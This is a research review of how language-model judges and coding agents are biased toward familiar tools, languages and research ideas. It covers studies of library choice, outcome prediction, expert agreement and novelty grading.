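In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) looked for patterns in mistakes made by six model judges. One pattern, which they call familiar knowledge bias, is that a judge prefers an answer containing well-known information, such as a common idiom, to one that does what the instruction asked. For instance, if the instruction is to write a new ending for "The early bird", the judge might choose "catches the worm". The model has probably seen such content many times, but Park and colleagues did not count how often anything appeared in training. A well-known saying is also highly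 predictable text, so these mistakes don't show whether the judges were responding to the content or to the wording.

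## Choosing software libraries and programming languages

When a model judges written descriptions, its preference for a method is hard to separate from its preference for the wording. Requests for software avoid much of this difficulty. If a user asks for a program without naming any tools, the model has to pick a programming language and usually some libraries, which are packages of ready-made code. Several libraries often do the same job, and researchers can read the program to see which one the model picked.

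### The defaults of eight models

Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, gave eight models 525 small Python tasks, three times each, and told them to use at least one external library, meaning one that does not come with Python. The researchers excluded tasks that named a library used in the task's reference solution. For 305 of the tasks, the reference solution did not use NumPy, a very common library for numerical work, but models used it for 192 of those tasks.

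That figure counts a task if any of 24 answers used NumPy, so it overstates how often a single model does this. For individual models, the count ranged from 76 to 165 of the 305 tasks. A reference solution is also only one way to do a task, so using NumPy isn't necessarily a mistake. The same few libraries still dominated when the researchers tested two models without the instruction to use an external library, so the instruction was not the cause for at least those two.

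Twist and colleagues also note that each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries, but this is weak evidence of narrow choices because the reference solutions used only 34.

Comparisons between similar libraries are more informative. For 58% of the tasks, at least one answer used pandas (2010), a library for working with tables of data. No answer used Polars (2020), a similar library whose GitHub following was growing twice as fast. When the researchers asked for initial code for a web server, 88% of answers used Flask (2010) and 9% used FastAPI (2018). Age and popularity do not explain every choice, though. For a distributed computing project, 52% of answers used Dask (2015) and 0.4% used Celery, which is six years older and has more followers. Celery may have suited the project less well.

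To test the choice of programming language, the researchers described five projects for which they considered Python a poor choice, such as a trading platform that must respond very quickly. Each model responded to each project description 100 times. Python was the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%). Rust, a fast language whose design prevents many memory errors, appeared in none of the 4,000 answers.

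### Recommending one tool and using another

In a third experiment, Twist and colleagues asked the same models to list the best libraries or languages for each project, in order. They compared this ranking with how often the model had used each one. Their measure was Kendall's τ, which for n items without ties is

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2),

where C is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

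For libraries, the correlation was statistically significant in 9 of the 40 combinations, where it ranged from 0.41 to 0.73. For languages, it was never significant.

The library result makes the mismatch between what models recommend and what they use look larger than it is. For the database project, all eight models recommended SQLAlchemy first and used it in at least 99% of their answers, yet none of the correlations was significant. When a model nearly always uses one library, its ranking by use contains too little information to correlate with a longer list of recommendations.

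The mismatch is much clearer for languages, because it also appears in a direct comparison. A model's first recommendation was also the language it used most in only 7 of 40 combinations. GPT-4o-mini ranked C++ first and Python fifth for the trading platform, then wrote Python every time. Seven of the eight models ranked Rust first or second for a library that runs many tasks in parallel, but none of them used it.

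A model may therefore use a language often when writing code without judging it to be the best choice. One plausible explanation is that requests for a recommendation and requests for code resemble different training text. Articles about the best language for a fast server compare languages and often praise Rust, whereas a request for code is usually followed by code, much of it in Python. The frequency effect concerns how models rate approaches, so counting the tools they use cannot establish it.

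The habit was also fairly easy to override. The researchers repeated the language requests with two models, adding an instruction to think step by step about which language to use, to double-check the choice, or to rank the languages before choosing. In 23 of 30 cases, the model then most often used the language it had originally recommended first. GPT-4o-mini, which had never used C++ for the trading platform, now used it in 66% to 100% of answers, depending on the instruction.

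### What coding agents chose in 2026

The newest of these eight models dates from November 2024. People now more often use coding agents, which plan a project, write its files and run the code themselves.

The preference for Python has persisted in at least one setting. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) examined research projects by three agents, Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code. The agents wrote nearly everything in Python and the rest as shell scripts (lists of commands for the operating system). None wrote a file in C, C++, Rust or Go, even for research on operating systems, where C and C++ are the usual languages.

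The preference for established libraries looks weaker in Amplifying's July 2026 report *What Fable Actually Chooses*, which tested Claude Code running Claude Fable 5. The agent received open-ended requests such as "add caching" in four starter projects, and 761 of its 810 responses contained an identifiable choice. To connect one kind of web project to a database, it chose Drizzle 13 times and the more established Prisma once, though it often mentioned Prisma. It never chose Redux, Jest or MongoDB, three well-known tools. But in some other categories the most common choice was even more dominant than before, and the agent chose GitHub Actions and Stripe every time in theirs.

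The agent also increasingly wrote its own code instead of using an existing tool. Fable 5 did this in 21.4% of its choices, up from 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same requests. Custom code was already the most common single answer in an earlier edition, Ong and Vikati's *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (2026), which covered three models. A model that simply favoured the most common named tool would not do this, although code for a simple cache may itself be common in training data.

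These results come from a company that sells similar tests to makers of software tools, and they cover only one developer's models. The choice of tool also depended heavily on the project, since the most common choice differed between projects in 13 of the 20 categories. Amplifying compared Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8, which has the same training cut-off date, and found that they chose the same tool for 80% of shared requests. Its conclusion that training data do not determine the preference goes too far, because models with the same cut-off date can have different training data.

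Agents working in existing projects use a much wider range of libraries. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 changes that agents had proposed to projects on GitHub, which imported 3,988 different external libraries. But only 1.3% of the changes added a library to the project's list of requirements, so most of the variety probably came from libraries the projects already used, which tells us little about the agents' own defaults.

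*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found Rust far more common, and Java less common, in newer projects, where coding agents are widespread. The paper suggests that Rust suits agents because its checks find many errors before a program runs and explain them in detail. But the people running these projects may have asked for Rust, so its growth does not show that agents choose it unprompted.

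### Good reasons to choose a common tool

A model may choose the tools it uses most reliably to write code. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 3,011 short programming problems in each of nine languages. All five did far worse in Erlang and Racket, two rarely used languages, and most of their failures there were programs that did not compile. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V3, the strongest of the five, beside results from *LoLBench* (2026), which tested 28 coding agents on much larger changes to existing software. The LoLBench figures are the average share of tests that failed before the change and passed after it.

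| Language | Short problems solved, DeepSeek-V3 | Tests passed in large projects, 28 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 79.8% | 31.7% |
| Java | 79.4% | 6.0% |
| C++ | 78.8% | 48.5% (with C) |
| Go | 76.8% | 13.5% |
| Rust | 71.2% | 46.3% |
| Erlang | 24.3% | not tested |
| Racket | 20.8% | not tested |

Poor performance is a good reason for a model to avoid Erlang, but a much weaker reason to avoid Rust. DeepSeek-V3 scored less than nine percentage points lower in Rust than in Python on the short problems, and in large projects the agents passed more tests in Rust. The projects differed between languages, though, so the Rust tasks may have been easier. Agents did best in Python on the stricter measure of fully completing a task. The strongest agent did so on 32% of the Python tasks, while no agent exceeded about 14% in Java, Go, Rust, or C and C++.

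Competence is probably a poorer explanation for choices between libraries. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) scored the quality of code that six models wrote with 170 Python libraries. Across 188 pairs of libraries that do similar jobs, quality differed substantially in about 11% of comparisons. In 86% of the pairs, which library led to better code depended on the model. Much of this variation may be noise, since most differences were small. Even so, competence that varies from model to model would not lead eight models to the same few libraries.

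If seeing a tool often in training makes a model better at using it, frequency could influence the model's choice without distorting its judgement. A foundation that wants a working program today has good reason to accept a tool that the model can use correctly. If the foundation's own experts will write the program, the model's skill matters much less, and a recommendation based on that skill would mislead them.

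Users' expectations may also explain part of the mismatch between the languages models recommend and the ones they use, though Twist and colleagues did not test this. Someone who asks for "the initial code" of a trading platform may want a prototype they can read and run at once, and Python suits that well. Their prompts included no numerical speed requirement and no information about who would maintain the program. A model could therefore recommend C++ for the finished platform and sensibly start in Python.

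Established libraries may also be better maintained. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) found that models answering programmers' questions tended to choose widely adopted libraries that need little maintenance and have permissive licences. A team that will depend on a library for years has reason to want these qualities, and wide adoption is some evidence of merit.

Commercial ties may matter too. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) set 20 tasks that required an online service, such as translation or file storage, for which several companies offered comparable products. They compared ten models from companies linked to such services with three that had no known link. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services more often than the unlinked models did, by 18.8 percentage points when it answered directly and 39.2 points when it worked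 as an agent. General popularity cannot easily explain this gap, because it should affect the unlinked models as well. Exposure might explain it if Google's training data contain unusually many documents about its own services, but the study did not measure causes.

### Did frequency cause the choices?

Twist and colleagues relied mainly on a library's age and its following on GitHub, and did not count how often any library or language appeared in training data. Their results show that models share strong defaults but do not isolate the cause. Pandas is older than Polars and has more documentation and users, and any of these could explain why models choose it.

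They argue that an even sample of GitHub would contain a more balanced mix of languages than the models' answers. They therefore suspect that developers gave extra weight to Python in the training data or encouraged it in post-training. But a model that usually gives its most probable answer could choose Python nearly every time even if Python had only a modest lead in the data.

The best evidence that exposure can influence the choice of a tool comes from *BiasBusters*, by Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025). They asked models to choose between five online services that could all do the same job, and rotated the order of the services in the prompt. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on about 3.5 million more tokens filled with the description of one service for identifying languages. The model chose that service 0.6% of the time before this training, 12.2% after a third of it,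 and 12.8% by the end.

Heavy exposure raised the service's share from almost nothing, but it stayed below the 20% that an even split would have given. The share also levelled off early, which suggests that further repetition adds little. Across the models in the study, the best predictor of a service's share was how closely its description matched the user's request, but this and six other features together explained less than 40% of the variation.

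This result is more direct evidence of a frequency effect than anything in the library study, because the researchers controlled the exposure and the services did the same job. But it covers only one service and one small model, and the added text described what the service does. The model may have chosen the service more often because it had learned to connect that description with users' requests, rather than because it had seen the name more often.

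## Judging which research ideas will succeed

Choosing between research ideas bears more directly on the frequency effect than choosing a software library does, because nobody knows which idea will work until someone tries it. Researchers have recently begun to measure how well models make such choices. The models' accuracy limits how large a bias can be, because a model that predicts results well can't be relying mainly on something that has little to do with them.

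### Predicting the result of an experiment

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) started from working programs for eight past machine-learning competitions, with tasks such as detecting toxic comments and predicting taxi fares. Three models proposed 288 changes to these programs, and each model implemented its own. The researchers asked for improvements in half of the cases and, to make outcomes vary more, for changes that looked reasonable but would worsen the score in the other half. The researchers excluded 19 changes because a run failed or a model gave no usable prediction.

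Five models then received the task, the existing program and its score, the idea and the new code, and predicted the new score. The researchers measured changes in standard deviations, so a change of 1 equals the typical spread of outcomes on that task. The table's last column is calculated from their published figures.

| Model | Variance explained | Direction right | Predicted change per unit of actual change | Actual change per unit of predicted change |
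|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% | 82% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41% | 78% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38% | 76% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 18% | 72% | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 13% | 69% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

Even the best model explained only about half of the variance, and this share varied widely by task, from 94% for toxic comments to 39% for dog breeds. This is still useful because, if outcomes follow a bell curve, Opus 5.5's top-ranked idea should achieve about 70% of the best idea's gain over the average idea.

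All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. Some underestimation is expected, because an unsure forecaster should predict cautiously, and the ideas that turn out best will then usually beat the forecast. Someone choosing what to fund needs to know how well ideas do when the model predicts a large gain. This can be estimated by dividing the variance explained by the slope of the fitted line, which for Opus 5.5 gives 0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80. When it predicted a gain of 1 standard deviation, the actual gain was therefore about 0.8 on average, so its predictions were, if anything, slightly too large.

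Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models were more optimistic about their own ideas (average difference 0.01 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.06 to 0.08). Since a model's own writing is usually more predictable to it, this is mild evidence that predictable wording did not raise the forecasts. The result contrasts with the strong self-preference that Pombal and colleagues found when models checked their own code. However, each of Bansal and colleagues' experiments ran only once and took at most 15 minutes, so larger projects could give different results.

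Such predictions already help research agents a little. In *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026), a model picked which of an agent's candidate solutions to run. The agent's average score on a set of machine-learning research tasks rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the model could also run small pilot experiments.

### Choosing experiments and learning from them

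Models do better when they can learn from results as they go. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set eight research tasks, such as selecting training data or defending a model against hostile prompts. The model under test described an experiment, a second model wrote the code and reported the results, and the first model then planned the next experiment. This continued for up to 40 hours of computing time on one specialised chip. The researchers also recruited 24 experts to do the same tasks, with the second model writing their code.

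Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time as the experts to reach the same score (an efficiency ratio of 2.3, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The comparison favored the experts, because it compared the average of a model's attempts with the best expert attempt on each task.

This is skill at investigating a problem someone else has chosen. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test whether models can tell which problems deserve attention. Feedback also reduces the effect of an initial bias. A model that overrates a common method will get poor results from it and can try something else. Similarly, in the earlier calculation, two passed trials nearly closed the gap between the common and rare flood methods. So a model could do well on these tasks and still give biased advice about methods nobody will test for years.

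The researchers also ran four of the tasks without telling the models how scoring worked or showing them any scores. The two models they tested were roughly half as efficient under these conditions, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. If the drop is real, the models judge noticeably worse with less feedback.

Feedback can't help with methods that a model never proposes. Another model classified 540 of the submissions by originality and found none with a component new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions had one either; 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined published components and 8% altered a component. Models are therefore not alone in sticking to known methods, which may be sensible with only 40 hours of computing time.

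### Agreeing with experts

Quick experiments cannot settle some research questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark from Anthropic, instead measures whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence.

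Claude Fable 5 did best, choosing the same proposal as the researcher in 60% of cases. Nearly all the other models were too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. With so few pairs, each figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Baig and colleagues compared the benchmark's labels with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion, and estimate that experts would agree with the labels 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

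Unreliable labels don't explain the whole gap between Fable 5 and the experts. On the 63 pairs where most comparisons with other researchers' scores supported the label, Fable 5 agreed with the label only 64% of the time.

Each proposal responded to a question, such as how to find attacks that existing safety tests would miss. Part of the problem was that when two proposals responded to the same question, models often chose the one that answered it more directly, even though the researchers had told them not to focus on this. Fable 5 agreed with the label on 31% of these 18 pairs when shown the question and on 47% when not. On the other 74 pairs, it agreed with the label 69% of the time when shown the questions.

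### Results and expert opinion

Bansal and colleagues used actual results to test whether models can tell which ideas will work. In *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues tested whether models choose the projects that experienced people would choose, which also depends on how important and feasible a project seems. A model could therefore do well on one test and badly on the other.

Experts can be poor at predicting results. Wen and colleagues asked 25 researchers which of two published ideas had won on more benchmarks, using 45 pairs about language models. Five researchers judged each pair, and the majority was right 48.9% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Individuals sided with the majority 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected if all five had guessed at random, since each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

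Scoring a model by its agreement with experts can hide a frequency effect. If hydrologists all learned the common flood method as students, they may favour it for that reason. A model with the same bias would agree with them perfectly, and a model without it would score lower. In an experiment by Greul and colleagues, students rated an idea higher if they had read it once before, which suggests that people can have such a bias. To show that a judge favours common methods more than it should, researchers need to know how well the methods work.

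Tests that compare a model's predictions with experimental results can miss a bias towards standard techniques, because they can include only ideas that someone has tried, usually ones that are quick to try. Standard techniques may well do best on short tasks with a clear score, in which case a model that favours them would predict the results accurately. Its bias would appear only when it judged slower or stranger ideas.

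### Recency, length and famous laboratories

Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 past comparisons and gave it a tool that searched for related papers. The system was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs. They also checked its predictions for shortcuts by testing whether three features that might sway people also swayed the system.

In a test for recency bias, the system was about as accurate on pairs where the newer idea won as on pairs where the older idea won. The same comparison for length showed a slight preference for longer descriptions. In a test for prestige bias, adding the names of ten famous laboratories, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to the descriptions of losing ideas barely changed the system's accuracy.

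They then had a language model suggest hundreds of other possible shortcuts, and kept the 289 that applied to a reasonable share of the pairs. On average, the system was right on 81% of pairs when a shortcut favoured the winning idea and 69% when it favoured the losing one. The system had some preference for complex and specialised ideas, but no notable preference for or against entirely new ones.

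None of these features directly measures how often an idea appeared in the training data. A long description can be about an obscure method, and a famous laboratory can publish a paper that almost nobody mentions. Recency comes closest, because every test pair included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended. In many pairs, the older idea could have appeared in that data but the newer one could not. If the model strongly favoured ideas from its training data, it should have done worse when the newer idea won, but it did not.

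This is evidence against a strong frequency effect in that system, but it has two limits. It compares some exposure with almost none, rather than 10,000 mentions with 100. The researchers also tested only the system they had trained on past results, and that training may have removed a bias, such as the untrained model's preference for older ideas when it was given only abstracts.

A similar study found a preference for newer ideas instead. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained small models on results from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their benchmark scores. On the easiest pairs of ideas, nearly all the trained models were more accurate when the newer idea was the better one. One model's justifications sometimes cited an idea's recency, although the descriptions gave no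 dates. Leaderboard scores tend to rise over time, so the models may have learned to favor newer methods. The researchers removed method names from the descriptions, so the study could not have detected a preference for common names.

### Novel ideas and later impact

Novelty ratings provide another kind of indirect evidence, since a model that favours what it has often seen might mark down unusual ideas. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each *TASTE* pair was more novel and, separately, which was better. The table shows how strongly these novelty scores correlated with the models' own choices and with the researchers' choices.

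| Model | Correlation with the model's choices | Correlation with the researchers' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.22 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.04 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.01 | 0.36 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.03 | 0.40 |

The researchers tended to prefer the proposals that models considered more novel, but the models' choices had almost no relation to novelty. Only Opus 5 leaned towards the less novel proposals, and its correlation of −0.22 is weak evidence with 92 overlapping pairs. This difference could mean that the models mildly prefer the familiar, or that the researchers were too fond of new ideas. Nobody has carried out the projects, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

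Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, compared a model's ratings with what researchers went on to publish. Llama 3.3 generated 200 research ideas, half of them after reading papers published before June 2023. Jiang then looked for similar papers among 27,589 published over the following 30 months. Each matching paper received a score of

impact = 0.6 × c + 0.4 × v,

where c is its number of citations, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and v is 1 if it appeared at a leading conference and 0 if not. An idea's score was that of its best match, or zero if nothing matched.

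A second model, Qwen3-32B, rated the same ideas. Among the 100 ideas based on earlier papers, those it rated as more novel tended to have lower impact scores, with a correlation of −0.29. For the other 100 ideas, the correlation was −0.14, which could be due to chance. Jiang concludes that models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. For example, Qwen3 gave 8 out of 10 to a broad proposal for a game-theoretic framework that matched no later paper, and 7.33 to a specific proposal for improving image generators that matched one.

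The correlation with novelty doesn't establish this on its own. An idea that differs from other work is less likely to resemble a later paper, so accurate novelty ratings could produce the same correlation. The ratings of expected impact are stronger evidence because they are closer to judgements of promise. They also correlated negatively with the score (−0.23) among the ideas based on earlier papers.

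The impact score is itself biased toward ideas that resemble what the field went on to do, which Jiang calls conformity bias. Suppose two ideas for forecasting floods are equally good, but 200 later papers deal with the first approach and two with the second. The first idea has many more chances to match a highly cited paper, and only its best match counts. An idea that nobody pursued gets zero, however well it would have worked. The study also didn't fully hide the future from Llama, whose training data run to December 2023, six months into the period its ideas were supposed to anticipate.

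Even so, the result does not support a frequency effect. If Qwen3 favoured approaches that many papers discuss, its ratings should have risen with a score that rewards popular approaches. But its overall ratings had almost no correlation with the score, and its impact ratings had a slightly negative one. This evidence is weak because Qwen3 was the only judge, and Jiang did not count how often any approach appeared in its training data.

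### Ratings of promise and counted exposure

As of December 2026, no published study appears to compare models' ratings of promise with how often the rated approaches occurred in their training data. The studies above measured recency, length, prestige, novelty or similarity to later papers, and each of these can differ greatly from that frequency.

Two other studies are closely related. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) found that models' quality scores for journal articles depend on the topic. The two models it compared, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-OSS-120B, favoured different topics, so at least one of them did so without good reason. But the models were rating finished articles rather than research ideas. *LLM-Metrics* (2026) treats a model's memory of a paper as a sign of how much exposure the paper had, and examines whether this predicts the paper's later impact,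 but not whether models rate the papers they remember as more promising.

Bansal and colleagues' data include an attempt to improve a leaf-identification program with label smoothing, a widely used technique that keeps a classifier from becoming too confident. It lowered the score by 1.16 standard deviations, but Opus 5.5 predicted a fall of only 0.31 and Kimi K3 predicted a tiny gain. The technique's good reputation may have biased the predictions, or the models may have misjudged this particular program. Data on how common each technique is would help here, because consistently overrating common techniques and underrating rare ones would be a sign of a frequency effect, but the researchers did not record it.

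### Training judges on past outcomes

Training a biased judge on which ideas succeeded may correct it. When Wen and colleagues did this, their system's accuracy rose from 51.9% to 77%. They describe the first figure as no better than guessing, but it may reflect some skill. They counted an answer as wrong if it changed when the two ideas were presented in the opposite order, so a judge that guessed separately each time would be right on only 25% of pairs. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from more consistent answers.

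The system was also right on 21 of 33 comparisons between an unpublished idea and a standard method. This suggests that it had learned something general, although the sample is small.

Mule and colleagues got similar results with a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. After training, it was right on 77.1% of pairs from leaderboards like those it was trained on, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. On recent leaderboards from other fields, such as speech synthesis and chemistry, it scored 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5. It may have learned some things about what works in general, along with patterns specific to one kind of leaderboard.

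Experimental results measure an idea's merit, but many fields have too few comparable results to train on, so some researchers have used signs of approval, such as citations, instead. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained judge models to predict which of two papers would receive more citations, using 720,341 pairs from the same field and period. Their best judge was right 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 reached 81.6% without this training, but the test papers dated from 2024 or earlier, so its training data may have included some of them and text that cited them. The trained judge did equally well on papers from 2025.

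*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether language-model judges could read a short description of a study's question and theory and predict which of four tiers of journal had published it. The best judge in each of eight fields was right 55.0% to 85.5% of the time, depending on the field, compared with 25% for guessing. In management research, the best judge scored 59.2%, a majority vote of journal editors and board members scored 41.6%, and eleven leading models averaged 31.1%.

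Both methods could teach a judge which topics are fashionable in a field. More people can cite a paper on a popular topic, and matching papers by field doesn't remove this advantage, because topics within a field differ in popularity. In one example from Tong, Li and colleagues, the trained judge correctly picked a paper on optimisation partly because it predicted that interest in the topic would last. Lasting interest is a good predictor of citations, but it is weak evidence that the paper's method works better than its rivals.

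Gong and colleagues warn that their judges may inherit a bias from the journals towards incremental work and dominant schools of thought. They argue that the judges are not just using superficial cues, because untrained models do little better than chance on the same descriptions. But the judges could have learned a superficial cue during training, such as which topics the top journals currently favour. When the researchers shortened the descriptions, the accuracy of one small judge fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so it had depended on details of the longer text. A larger judge's accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%.

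Journals also change what they reward. A judge trained on management papers from 2015 to 2020 was right on 46.7% of papers from the second half of 2025 onwards, compared with 58.3% for one trained on more recent papers. The judge trained on older papers put about 50% too many papers in the top tier. Gong and colleagues attribute this to rising standards and recommend regular retraining. Retraining would keep a judge in line with current opinion, including any fashions.

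Even a few examples can have a similar effect. When Baig and colleagues showed models some of the researchers' past scores and comments, the models often learned only which techniques each researcher liked. This helped some models predict the researchers' choices, but it doesn't show which proposals are better.

Training a judge on approval, such as citations, could make a frequency effect harder to notice, because favouring common approaches would improve the judge's measured accuracy. Such a judge might recommend the flood-forecasting method that more hydrologists work on and correctly predict that it would attract more citations, even if a rarer method gave better forecasts.

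## Judging whether a research idea is new

Judgments about novelty affect which ideas people pursue, even though an idea's novelty is separate from its promise. Funders often want original work, and a researcher who hears that someone has already answered a question will probably drop it. To judge whether an idea is new, a language model has to compare it with earlier work, and much of the model's information about that work comes from training.

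A judge that favors familiar ideas might undervalue new ones, as the medical scientists may have done with the most novel grant proposals. It might also mistake a familiar idea for a new one. Exposure should normally lower a model's novelty rating, since a flood method that appears in 10,000 training documents is probably old. If exposure also raised the model's estimate of the method's promise, the two effects could cancel out in an overall score.

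### Grades that bunch in the middle

*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) introduces RINoBench, a benchmark built from 1,381 papers submitted in 2022 and 2023 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers had scored each paper for novelty, and the benchmark includes only papers on which they roughly agreed. A language model reduced each paper to a short description of its idea. The judges read this description with the abstracts of about 25 related papers, then graded the idea from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel).

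Seven models graded the novelty of 277 of the ideas. Reviewers had considered 15 of these not novel at all, and no model gave any of them the correct grade of 1. Schopf and Färber see this as a bias against calling ideas unoriginal. But the models also rarely gave a correct 5. They mostly chose 3 or 4, so they tended to overrate the least original ideas and underrate the most original ones. The most accurate models were off by 0.93 points on average, whereas a judge that gave every idea a 3 would have been off by only 0.86.

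*Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) found the same bunching in newer models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. The models' written reasons covered about 60% to 80% of the points in the reviewers' justifications, so their reasoning seems to have been better than their grades. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict the reviewers' grades from the internal states of open models that had just finished reasoning about an idea. On a measure that counts all five grades equally, the classifiers scored 20 to 25 out of 100, compared with 15 to 17 for commercial models that gave grades directly. The classifiers' scores are still poor, but they suggest that models hold some information about novelty that their grades leave out.

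Reviewers' novelty scores are an imperfect standard because they partly reflect a paper's overall quality. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, selected the ICLR papers with the highest and lowest novelty scores. Nearly all the high scorers had been accepted and nearly all the low scorers rejected. The ratings of a model judge, RAG-Novelty, had a correlation of 0.69 with the reviewers' scores for technical novelty. The correlation was still 0.68 when the researchers replaced the judge's summary of related work with one for a random other paper, and the correlation disappeared when they looked only at accepted papers. The judge was apparently rating quality from the title and abstract.

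Liu and Zhai also devised tests that need no human grades. In one, they added an exact copy of a paper to the earlier work, which should lower the paper's novelty score. RAG-Novelty's score fell in only 28% of cases, while a simple measure of text similarity caught nearly every copy. A judge can therefore miss a familiar idea even when it has the evidence.

### Preferring ideas that models wrote

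Other studies compared ideas from models with ideas from real papers. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) introduced RQ-Bench, a set of 1,434 research questions addressed in recent computer science papers. Models read the earlier papers behind each question and proposed five of their own. In one test, which used 50 sets of earlier papers, two human experts and two model judges compared the published paper's question with the best of GPT-5.5's five and decided which was less obvious.

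| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Second expert | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The disagreement is large, but choosing the best of its five questions favoured GPT-5.5. Even if its questions were no better than the authors' on average, the highest-scoring of five would often beat a single question by luck. The experts also agreed with each other on only 60% of the comparisons.

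The judges may also have noticed a real difference. The authors' questions measured as closer in meaning to the earlier papers than the models' questions did. But the experts found many of GPT-5.5's questions narrow and too tied to those papers. A question can differ from earlier work in its details and still be obvious.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked on a much larger scale in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They took puzzles from scientists' own papers, had 26 models propose hypotheses, and collected 25,139 sets of ratings from the scientists. Model judges rated these hypotheses and the papers' original ones on a nine-point scale. For novelty, DeepSeek-R1 gave the model-written hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the original ones 6.20. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them averages of 6.67 and 4.36.

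Bao and colleagues note that none of their expert evidence supports this preference. But the scientists rated only the model-written hypotheses, so their ratings can't directly show that the judges were wrong. The judges did predict expert opinion poorly, as the correlation between their ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35 on any quality. Jiang also found that ideas rated as more novel tended to have less later impact, which suggests further caution about such ratings.

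The same study tested whether perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, indicates novelty. Perplexity did little better than chance at identifying which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated as more novel, probably because it mostly reflects an idea's wording.

### Common patterns in new ideas

One possible reason model-written ideas are overrated is that each looks original on its own, while many follow the same pattern. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, collected 11,683 papers in machine learning and natural science. For each paper, they gave nine models the titles and abstracts of four to eight closely related earlier papers and asked for a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then classified all the human and model ideas by motive and method.

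Depending on the model, 47% to 64% of ideas aimed to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of human ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 23% to 39% of model ideas and 5% of human ones. Human researchers more often replaced one part of a method or separated two things that earlier work had treated together. The instruction to find gaps across several papers may have encouraged models to combine approaches, but the pattern also appeared with other prompts.

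Chen and colleagues' figures for human papers make it less likely that this pattern has a simple explanation in training-data frequency. Their classification had seven types of motive and seven types of method, so an even split would put about 14% of papers in each type. Connecting and combining were both below that, so a model that copied the proportions in published papers, or exaggerated whatever was most common, would not favour them. Training data include much more than research papers, though, so these figures do not rule frequency out. Chen and colleagues also describe the models as choosing and combining "high-frequency" technical concepts, but they counted those concepts in the ideas, not in any training data.

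Training-data frequency is a more plausible explanation for why models rarely predict that an expected effect will be absent. In the study by Bao and colleagues, a few authors had made such a prediction, but for 91% of their papers, none of the models did. Scientists publish few results of this kind, so few appear in training data. Base models did not consistently make more of these predictions than models with post-training, which suggests that post-training is not the main cause. The researchers did not test whether changing the training data would make a difference.

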